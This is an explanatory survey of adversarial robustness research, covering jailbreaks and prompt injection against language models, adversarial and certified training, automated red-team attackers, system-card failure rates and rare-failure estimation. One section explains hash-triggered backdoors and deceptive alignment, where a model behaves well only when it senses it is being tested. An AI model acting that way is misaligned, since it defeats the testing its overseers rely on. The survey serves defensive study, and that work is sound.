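A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Attackers mostly look for two kinds of input. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction, often hidden in an email, webpage or file, that gets the model to act against the people it is working for.

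*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) argues that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier has to withstand only small changes to the pixels of a given photograph, while a language model has to withstand nearly everything that anyone could type, because any input that draws out a harmful answer counts as a failure.

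With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens, far fewer than the $10^{3780}$ allowed images around a CIFAR-10 photograph. But the images are easier to search, because an attacker can use the gradient to choose small changes to pixel values. An attacker changing text has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient predicts the effect of a replacement poorly.

Failures are also harder to recognize in language models than in image classifiers. An image classifier fails when its label is wrong, but whether a paragraph is harmful is a matter of judgment, which researchers usually leave to another language model. Rando and colleagues list several ways this can produce misleading results. The judge may count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. An attack may fool the judge as well as the model. And a defense that filters its outputs with the same judge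 automatically gets a perfect score. A model that refuses every request also looks perfectly safe, so trainers have to measure usefulness separately.

The problem may be easier for language models than for image classifiers in one respect, because a language model never has to produce certain outputs, while a classifier must be able to give every label in the right circumstances. Rando and colleagues mention this view but don't share its optimism.

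### Training on collected attacks

The simplest form of adversarial training replaces the inner maximization with a list. Let $P$ be a pool of attacked texts $x'$, each paired with the response $y$ that the trainer wants, and let $D$ be a set of ordinary examples. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x',y) \in P}\left[L(\theta, x', y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right].$$

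In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked the current model in each round of training to add 200 new examples to the pool, then trained it on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They mostly studied language models adapted to sort text into two classes, such as spam and normal email, so they didn't need a judge.

On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, which added only 1,000 attacked texts to the pool. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most robust image classifiers.

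The robustness from adversarial training carried over to some attacks that the models hadn't trained on. During training, the attack always added its text at the end of the prompt. When Howe and colleagues moved the added text to a point 90% of the way through the prompt, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably robust. Image classifiers have the same weakness when an attacker switches to a different norm, which is a measure of how much the image has been changed.

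*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, some of which trained models on attacks. Most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them.

### Perturbing the internal representation

Latent adversarial training avoids searching for text. It alters the activations, the numbers that a layer inside the network computes from the input. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations for a text $x$, the trainer solves

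$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|v| \le r} L(\theta, h(x)+v, y)\right],$$

where the loss now depends on the altered activations and $r$ limits how far the attacker can move them. Activations vary continuously, so the attacker can follow gradients again, as with images.

Suppose a model produces a harmful answer when the score $w \cdot h - b$ is positive, where $h$ is the vector of activations at one layer. If the weights $w$ have length 2, a perturbation of length $r$ to $h$ can raise the score by at most $2r$. For a prompt that scores −3, a perturbation of length 1 can raise the score only to −1, so no text whose activations are within a distance of 1 of that prompt's can cause the failure, including texts nobody has thought of. A perturbation of length 2 can raise the score to +1, so the guarantee doesn't extend to that distance. In a real network, the computation after that layer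 isn't linear, so the trainer can only search approximately for the worst perturbation and has no such proof.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) says this method can work even when failing texts are hard to find. It cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), who reported that the method made language models more robust to persistent harmful behaviours. Howe and colleagues say it finds training examples with less computation than text attacks do, which might shift the balance towards the defender, but they didn't test this.

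### An attacker that learns too

Instead of collecting attacks, a developer can train a second language model to produce them, much as Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the largest published example. OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as a varied group of defending models, using as much computation as some of its largest training runs after pretraining. Let $A_\phi$ be the attacker with parameters $\phi$, and let $F(\theta, a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ causes a valid failure and 0 otherwise. The two objectives are

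$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_\phi}\left[F(\theta, a)\right], \qquad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_\phi}\left[R(\theta, a)\right].$$

A defender earns the reward $R$ only if it resists the attack and finishes its original task, so it can't earn the reward by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new weaknesses to keep earning its own reward.

GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios that differed from its training, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Rando and colleagues had written that manual attacks still beat automated ones, but that is no longer true for this kind of test.

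OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. The success rate of one class of attack, which an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to under 10%. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities.

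OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest failure rate, failing on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test scenarios were new to the model, but it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its failure rate may be higher against a new attacker. KataGo also learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, then lost to a newly trained one. A fairer test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers for later models.

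### What attack and defense cost

Howe and colleagues tested models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and found that, without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another even though it was over 50 times larger. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares three sizes of a newer model and finds that the benefit of size depends on the kind of attack.

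With adversarial training, larger models need fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each round costs more. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep a success rate of 2% as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results roughly follow straight lines, so

$$\text{attack computation} \;\propto\; (\text{training computation})^s.$$

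The slope $s$ was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of ½, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

However, the slope describes how fast the required computation grows, and the defender may start from a good position. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining computation on a single email succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining computation, the same attack computation succeeded less than 10% of the time. The adversarial training therefore used about as much computation as attacking ten emails, and it is done once to protect every email, while this attacker must run a new attack for each one.

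Attacking larger models also took more computation relative to defending them. If that trend continued, a large enough model would take more computation to attack than to defend. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it depends on extrapolating from one kind of attack on fairly simple tasks.

### Failure rates in 2026

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. The failure rates in these cards reflect everything that went into a model, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of adversarial training, but they do measure the failures that remain after it.

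Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers two tests of prompt injection. One uses a fixed set of attacks across 37 scenarios, all devised by people in public competitions. The other uses an attacker that the security company Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran unchanged against newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario.

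| Model | Fixed attacks, success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker, share of attempts | Trained attacker, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 does best against the fixed attacks, but Opus 5 is more robust against the trained attacker, which succeeded against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in only 7 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic warns that testing against fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security. These figures include a fallback that passes some requests to an older model, but they leave out safeguards aimed at prompt injection, which reduced the number of scenarios in which Fable 5.1 was broken to 18.

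The trained attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, while real attackers usually don't know the exact setting and may get caught if they keep trying. But the trained attacker never trained against Fable 5.1, so its success rate isn't an upper limit.

OpenAI's results also vary with the kind of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the GPT-5.6 system card lists failure rates of 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna when the malicious instruction arrives through a tool, such as a webpage or an email. All three rates are far above the 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct attacks. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks, the later GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques.

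The success rate of a single attempt can be a poor guide to what a persistent attacker achieves. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In one coding environment, all 200 attempts against the model failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, ten attempts would have succeeded 86% of the time. So some cases must be much harder to break than others, and an attacker who can choose among them will choose the easy ones.

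### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model passes $n$ independent trials, drawn at random from the inputs it will meet in use. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is about $e^{-pn}$. This chance drops to 5% when $pn = \ln 20$, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, or 300 failures per million uses. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

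The bound doesn't cover deliberate attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random. Someone who finds one failing prompt can send it as often as they like, even if ordinary users would rarely type it.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it refused in testing might still produce a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this probability for each test prompt, then use the highest estimates to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

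They rely on a pattern in the extreme cases. Let $p_n$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$, the score $-\ln(-\ln p_n)$ tends to rise in a straight line as $\ln n$ rises. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies the logarithm of $p_n$ by the same factor:

| One prompt in | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ (measured) |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ (measured) |
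| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% (forecast) |

In this invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third at each step. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have produced no failures, yet the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to fail about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts seeking dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. Each fit uses only the ten highest scores, so it is sensitive to which prompts are in the test. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution,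 and an attacker who adapts to the model breaks that assumption.

### Estimating failures without finding one

Wu and Hilton studied much rarer events. In small language models with one, two or four layers, they tried to estimate how often random text would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They used about four billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, but their estimation methods could run the model only 65,536 times.

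One approach, importance sampling, draws texts from a distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose only one text triggers the event, and its probability is $10^{-9}$. If the new distribution produces this text 1% of the time, each hit counts as $10^{-9}/10^{-2} = 10^{-7}$ of a hit. Hits make up 1% of the samples, so the estimate is the correct $10^{-9}$.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a failure that never appears in the samples. For example, if a failure requires two independent internal conditions, each of which occurs on one text in 10,000, its probability is $10^{-8}$, but 65,536 samples are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately. Wu and Hilton's best version splits the activations from each sample into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different samples, which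 gives about four billion artificial cases.

Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation in tests. However, it has to find failing texts, so using it to lower the estimated probability of failure amounts to ordinary adversarial training. With activation extrapolation, trainers could adjust the model's parameters to reduce the estimate without having any failing texts.

The comparison also had a flaw. Many estimates were exactly zero, where the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton corrected the estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those probabilities in real use. They found that searching for text often fails completely on the rarest events, and that recombining activations tends to overestimate probabilities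 because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other.

Their own method splits the estimate into stages in the space of activations. A probability of $10^{-8}$ could become eight stages, each keeping the tenth of cases closest to failure. This method was usually more accurate than recombination when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Both studies concern single tokens in tiny models, which is far from predicting whether a large model will ever carry out a harmful plan.

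### Inputs the trainer cannot construct

Wu and Hilton give an example where it is easy to estimate the probability of an output but infeasible to find an input that produces it. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits, called a hash. Nobody has published a practical way to find a text with a given hash. But hashes behave as if they were random, so the probability of any particular one is about $2^{-256}$, or $10^{-77}$.

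A model could behave well unless the hash of its input equals some fixed value. Even a trainer who discovered this rule inside the network couldn't write a text that triggers it. The model behaves the same with or without the rule on every text the trainer can write, so training on those texts creates no pressure to remove the rule. Someone who picked a secret text, computed its hash and planted the rule could trigger it at any time. For any other attacker, finding a text that triggers it is as infeasible as it is for the trainer.

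Failures can also have triggers that don't involve cryptography. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only if it finds them. A trainer can fake the signs of real use, but a model that recognized every fake would pass every test. It would fail only when it saw genuine evidence of real use, which the trainer can't produce in advance.

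Training can change how a model handles inputs that were not in the training data. A model that has learned a general rule against some behaviour may follow it even on inputs that nobody could have written. Some evidence for this comes from larger models that stayed robust when attack text moved to a new position, although the same models failed when it moved further. It is also not obvious why ordinary training would produce an elaborate hash check that never affects the loss. But the training data can't determine whether a model learns the general rule, because models with and without it fit the data equally well. The outcome depends on the tendencies of the training method.

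Trainers can also relax the specification, requiring the model to behave well under a wider set of internal conditions than real text is known to produce. In the hash example, the trainer doesn't need the secret text if they can find the activation that represents "the hash matches", because they can switch it on directly and train the model to behave well anyway. Latent adversarial training does something similar without knowing which activation matters, and lowering an estimate from activation extrapolation might too.

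This works only if the relaxed set includes the activations the real trigger would cause. In the earlier example, training with $r = 1$ gives no protection against a trigger that moves the activations by 2. A larger $r$ covers more triggers, but it also trains the model on internal states that no text can produce, which may make it less useful. Without the trigger, the trainer can't measure how large $r$ needs to be.

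## Can proofs or run-time checks remove the attacker's advantage?

A proof removes the attacker's advantage within the perturbation set it covers, because it rules out every failure there. But at a perturbation size of 8/255, the best certified networks discussed below have proofs for only 36–40% of CIFAR-10 test images, and they misclassify almost half of the test images even when these are unaltered. A run-time check can put attacking in a harder complexity class than defending, but an exact check must solve an NP-hard problem for every input.

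### Training on an upper bound

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the inputs an attack finds, which can be well below the worst-case loss. Certified training lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. If that bound falls below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), no allowed input causes an error.

The usual way to compute such a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts from the range of values that each pixel can take, and works out for each layer a range that must contain every neuron's value. Suppose a layer computes $Wz + b$, and the ranges of its inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$. The ranges of its outputs then have

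$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the range.

Take a network with one pixel $x = 0.5$, a budget of 0.2 and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.2.$$

The prediction is right when the margin $m$ is positive.

| Quantity | Range from IBP | True range |
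|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| $h_1$ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| $m$ | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The network is robust here, but IBP can't prove it. The ranges are exact until the last step, where IBP combines $h_1 = 0.3$, which requires $x = 0.3$, with $h_2 = 0.2$, which requires $x = 0.7$. The bound is loose because IBP ignores that both neurons depend on the same pixel.

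With two-class cross-entropy, the true worst-case loss is 0.64 and the IBP bound is 0.74. A gradient attack that starts anywhere above $x = 0.5$ stops where the margin is flat at 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.55.

A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the range at $x = 0.5$, where the second neuron switches on. IBP then gives $m \ge 0.1$ on each half, which proves robustness. Complete verifiers work this way, but each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of pieces, so 50 such neurons could produce about $10^{15}$ pieces. A verifier can also bound $h_2$ by a linear function of the pixel. Over the whole range, $h_2 \le \frac{1}{2}(x - 0.3)$, so $m \ge \frac{1}{2}x - 0.05 \ge 0.1$. The bound of 0.1 is exact here, though linear bounds are usually loose in larger networks.

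IBP's bounds also get looser with depth. Suppose one layer replaces two values $a$ and $b$ with $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the next layer recovers $a$ and $b$ by taking half the sum and half the difference. If the biases keep every ReLU switched on, the two layers together return $a$ and $b$ unchanged, but IBP doubles the width of both ranges. Ten such pairs of layers make the ranges 1,024 times too wide. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) note in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, that IBP's error grows exponentially with depth.

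### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Certified training changes the weights to tighten the bound. In the small network, removing $h_2$ from the margin raises the lower end of the IBP range from −0.1 to the true minimum of 0.1. But the network may have needed that neuron to classify other images. This is one reason certified networks are less accurate.

A tighter bound should therefore help by forcing fewer such changes. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) prove that, with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter bound can never lower certified accuracy. They trained the same MNIST network with five bounds, using a budget of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1. The tightness score measures how much each bound can certify on an ordinarily trained network.

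| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Training with IBP, the loosest bound, gave the best network. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so its lower score must come from the optimizer finding worse parameters.

Jovanović and colleagues trace this partly to jumps in the loss. Suppose the input to a ReLU ranges from −1 to $u$. CROWN bounds the output from below by 0 if $u$ is at most 1, and by the input itself if $u$ is larger. When a small change in the weights moves $u$ from 0.99 to 1.01, the lowest value the bound allows falls from 0 to −1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. Other tight bounds have no jumps, but they depend on the weights in a more complicated way than IBP's bounds do. When the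 researchers modified a bound to fix one of these problems, they often made another worse.

Newer methods use IBP but give it less weight. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

With $\alpha = ½$, this gives 0.65 for the small network, close to the true worst-case loss of 0.64. But the mixture isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. A verifier has to certify the network after training.

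In two methods from 2026, the model being trained (the student) also learns from a teacher that has had ordinary adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the student's internal features to match the teacher's. Melis and colleagues instead train the student's probabilities on attacked images to match the teacher's on unaltered ones.

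### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

All the networks in this table use ReLUs:

| Method | Unaltered, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Unaltered, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone (Mao and colleagues) | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
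| Matching features (De Palma) | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| Matching probabilities (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

The best newer method certifies about nine points more than IBP alone at 2/255, but only about half a point more at 8/255, where Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled. When they repeated training with different random seeds, results had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, so the ranking at 8/255 is unreliable. They also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the test images, and that tuning on separate images gave consistently worse results at 2/255. Each certificate is still valid for its image, but the published percentages are probably too high for new images.

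A different kind of network does better at 8/255. If a network's scores can change by at most $L$ times the distance an input moves, $L$ is called its Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to build networks with a known constant by limiting every layer, since the product of the layers' constants bounds the constant of the whole network. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the prediction then can't change within

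$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and a lead of 0.5, that radius is 0.35. Running the network once gives both the prediction and the certificate. SortNet, a network of this kind designed for limits on how much each pixel can change, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255 and classifies 54.84% of unaltered images correctly. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is only 56.94%.

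These scores are far below the 73.71% of the best attack-tested model on RobustBench, but that model has 366 million parameters and trained on 300 million generated images, while the ReLU networks in the table have seven layers and trained only on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they also trained the seven-layer network with PGD. It scored 35.93% under AutoAttack and 78.71% on unaltered images. A certified version scored 36.11% under a similarly strong attack, but only 52.71% on unaltered images. For this small network, then, certified training gave about the same robust accuracy as plain PGD but lowered ordinary accuracy by 26 points. A newer form of adversarial training was more robust than either, scoring 42.48% under attack.

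It is unclear whether certified training would gain as much from larger networks. IBP's bounds get looser as networks get deeper, and verification is already slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, using a high-end graphics processor and 14 processor cores. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and gave the same trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy.

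### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a network's answer with a vote. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common class. If a noisy copy gets that class with probability at least $p > ½$, no change shorter than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in Euclidean distance can alter the winner of the vote. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For $p = 0.9$ it is 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius is about 0.64.

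Moving the image moves its cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so after a short move the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The vote changes fastest if the network has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For $p = 0.9$, that boundary is 0.64 from the image, and the vote becomes a tie only when the image reaches it. Any other network with the same $p$ keeps at least as many votes after the same move. The argument doesn't depend on the network's structure, so it applies to networks of any size. However, the network has to recognize noisy images, and more noise hides more detail.

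The guarantee covers only changes within that Euclidean distance, because the proof depends on how far the cloud moves. A distance of 0.64 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is about 2.9/255 per colour value. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per value requires a radius of 1.74, and at this noise level $p$ would have to be about 99.975%. De Palma notes that smoothing works best for Euclidean limits. Rotating a picture slightly can easily move it further than 0.64, even though the picture still shows the same object.

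The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the defender can't compute $p$ exactly and has to estimate it from samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the top class must win about 96% of 1,000 votes, or 90.6% of 100,000, to show that $p \ge 0.9$ with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the defender can certify a radius of only about 1.9. That certificate takes 100,000 runs of the network for one image, while a Lipschitz network needs one. Brau and colleagues consider the amount of computation and the lack of certainty the two main obstacles to using the method.

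### A check that attacks its own input

Marro and Lombardi's theorem on the hardness of robust training applies to defenses that choose the parameters in advance. They avoid it with Counter-Attack, a defense that checks each input when it arrives. The defense runs an attack that searches within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the input for another input with a different label. If the attack finds one, the defense flags the original input and either rejects it or passes it to a slower model or a person. Otherwise the defense returns the network's label.

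Suppose an attacker changes $x$ into $x'$, at most $\varepsilon$ away, and the label changes. Then $x$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$ and has a different label, so an exact search around $x'$ will find it and flag $x'$. The printed theorem is stated for attacks with a radius "greater than or equal to" $\varepsilon$, but this argument holds only up to $\varepsilon$, the range assumed in the paper's later discussion.

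To get past the check, an attacker has to move further than $\varepsilon$ and find an $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \text{ is wrong, and } f(x'') = f(x') \text{ for every } x'' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x'.$$

The attacker's problem has the form "there is an $x'$ such that for every $x''$", and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, like robust training. Running the check only requires solving an NP-complete problem, so the attacker has the harder problem if the usual conjectures are true. Marro and Lombardi also show that no defense can widen this gap further, because attacking a system is at most one level of the polynomial hierarchy harder than running it.

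The result is again about the worst case. Attacks become easy in practice if the attacker can change the input by much more than $\varepsilon$, for instance by replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

The check also flags unaltered images that are close to a failure. The record CIFAR-10 model's accuracy drops by about 20 points under attack, so an exact check at 8/255 would flag at least about 20% of the unaltered test images. For the model of Mądry and colleagues, it would flag at least 43%. Counter-Attack therefore works best with a network that is already robust, and Marro and Lombardi present it as a complement to robust training.

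Some attackers may only want the system to refuse to answer. An image whose nearest failure is 12/255 away passes a check at 8/255. If an attacker moves the image 8/255 towards that failure, the failure is only 4/255 away, so the system flags the image. The theorem explicitly excludes such attacks. To keep answering under attack, the network would have to be robust at 16/255.

An exact check also takes a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi's comparison of heuristics with an exact solver used roughly one core-hour per search, on networks with at most about 80,000 parameters. A check may need less, because that figure includes the heuristic attacks and because finding the nearest failure can take longer than deciding whether one exists within $\varepsilon$. But the record CIFAR-10 model has over 4,000 times as many parameters, and the computation needed for an exact search can grow exponentially.

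A check that uses a heuristic attack flags only inputs that have a change of label nearby, but it may miss some successful attacks. Marro and Lombardi found that their heuristics overestimated the distance to that change by small amounts, consistently enough that a defender could correct for them, but they measured this on ordinary test images. An attacker who knows the check can look for an $x'$ around which the heuristic's search gets stuck, much as Tramèr and colleagues defeated a detector by adapting to it. A check that computes a lower bound on the distance never misses an attack within $\varepsilon$, but it flags some safe inputs.

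### Choosing a model at random

A defender can also train several models and pick one at random for each input. If $q_k$ is the probability of picking model $k$, and $\ell_k(\delta)$ is 1 when the change $\delta$ fools that model and 0 otherwise, the defender solves

$$\min_q \max_\delta \sum_k q_k\,\ell_k(\delta).$$

This is much easier than training because the sum is linear in $q$. For a finite list of models and attacks, the minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium, and linear programming finds it efficiently.

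Suppose two models have these accuracies under two attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% |
| Model B | 30% | 70% |
| A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.6 | 50% | 50% |

A alone guarantees 20%, and B alone guarantees 30%. The mixture guarantees an average of 50% against either attack. An attacker who picks between the two attacks with equal probability can limit any mixture to 50%.

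This guarantee covers only the listed attacks. If a third attack cuts both models to 20%, it cuts every mixture to 20% too. The defender has to search the whole perturbation set again to find out whether such an attack exists. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can't see which model the system picked or keep trying. If the system picks a model again for each attempt, an attack that fools one of two equally likely models has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

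Models also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3. On 452 of the 10,000 test images, none of the six had a certificate. If the networks failed independently, there would be almost no such images. Randomizing among the networks could still help on some of these images, because a change that fools one network may not fool the others.

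### What each option costs

| Option | Guarantee | Accuracy or answers lost | Computation | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training with a verifier | Certain, for each certified image | About 26 points of ordinary accuracy in the seven-layer comparison | Up to 1,000 seconds per image | Small ReLU networks |
| Lipschitz network | Certain, for each certified image | SortNet gets 55% of unaltered images right at 8/255 | One run of the network | SortNet has results up to Tiny-ImageNet |
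| Randomized smoothing | Highly probable, mainly for Euclidean changes | Depends on the noise | Up to 100,000 runs per image | Any network that can handle noise |
| Exact run-time check | No unflagged attack within $\varepsilon$ | Refuses every input near a change of label | Roughly one core-hour per input | About 80,000 parameters |
| Heuristic run-time check | None against attacks it misses | Refuses most of the same inputs | Several attacks per input | Any network that researchers can attack |
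| Random choice of model | Average accuracy against listed attacks | Depends on the models | Training several models | Any network |

Lipschitz networks are the best choice when a guarantee must be both certain and quick to compute, and smoothing is the most practical way to get certificates for a large network. An exact run-time check is realistic only for tiny networks and for tasks where refusing to answer is acceptable. A heuristic check may still be worth running on larger networks, because the attacker then has to fool the network and the check at the same time.

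All the certificates also require the defender to define which changes count as small. That is straightforward for pixel values but not for jailbreaks, which needn't resemble any original prompt. A proof that a language model gives the same answer to slightly altered prompts would not rule out a harmful answer to a completely new prompt.
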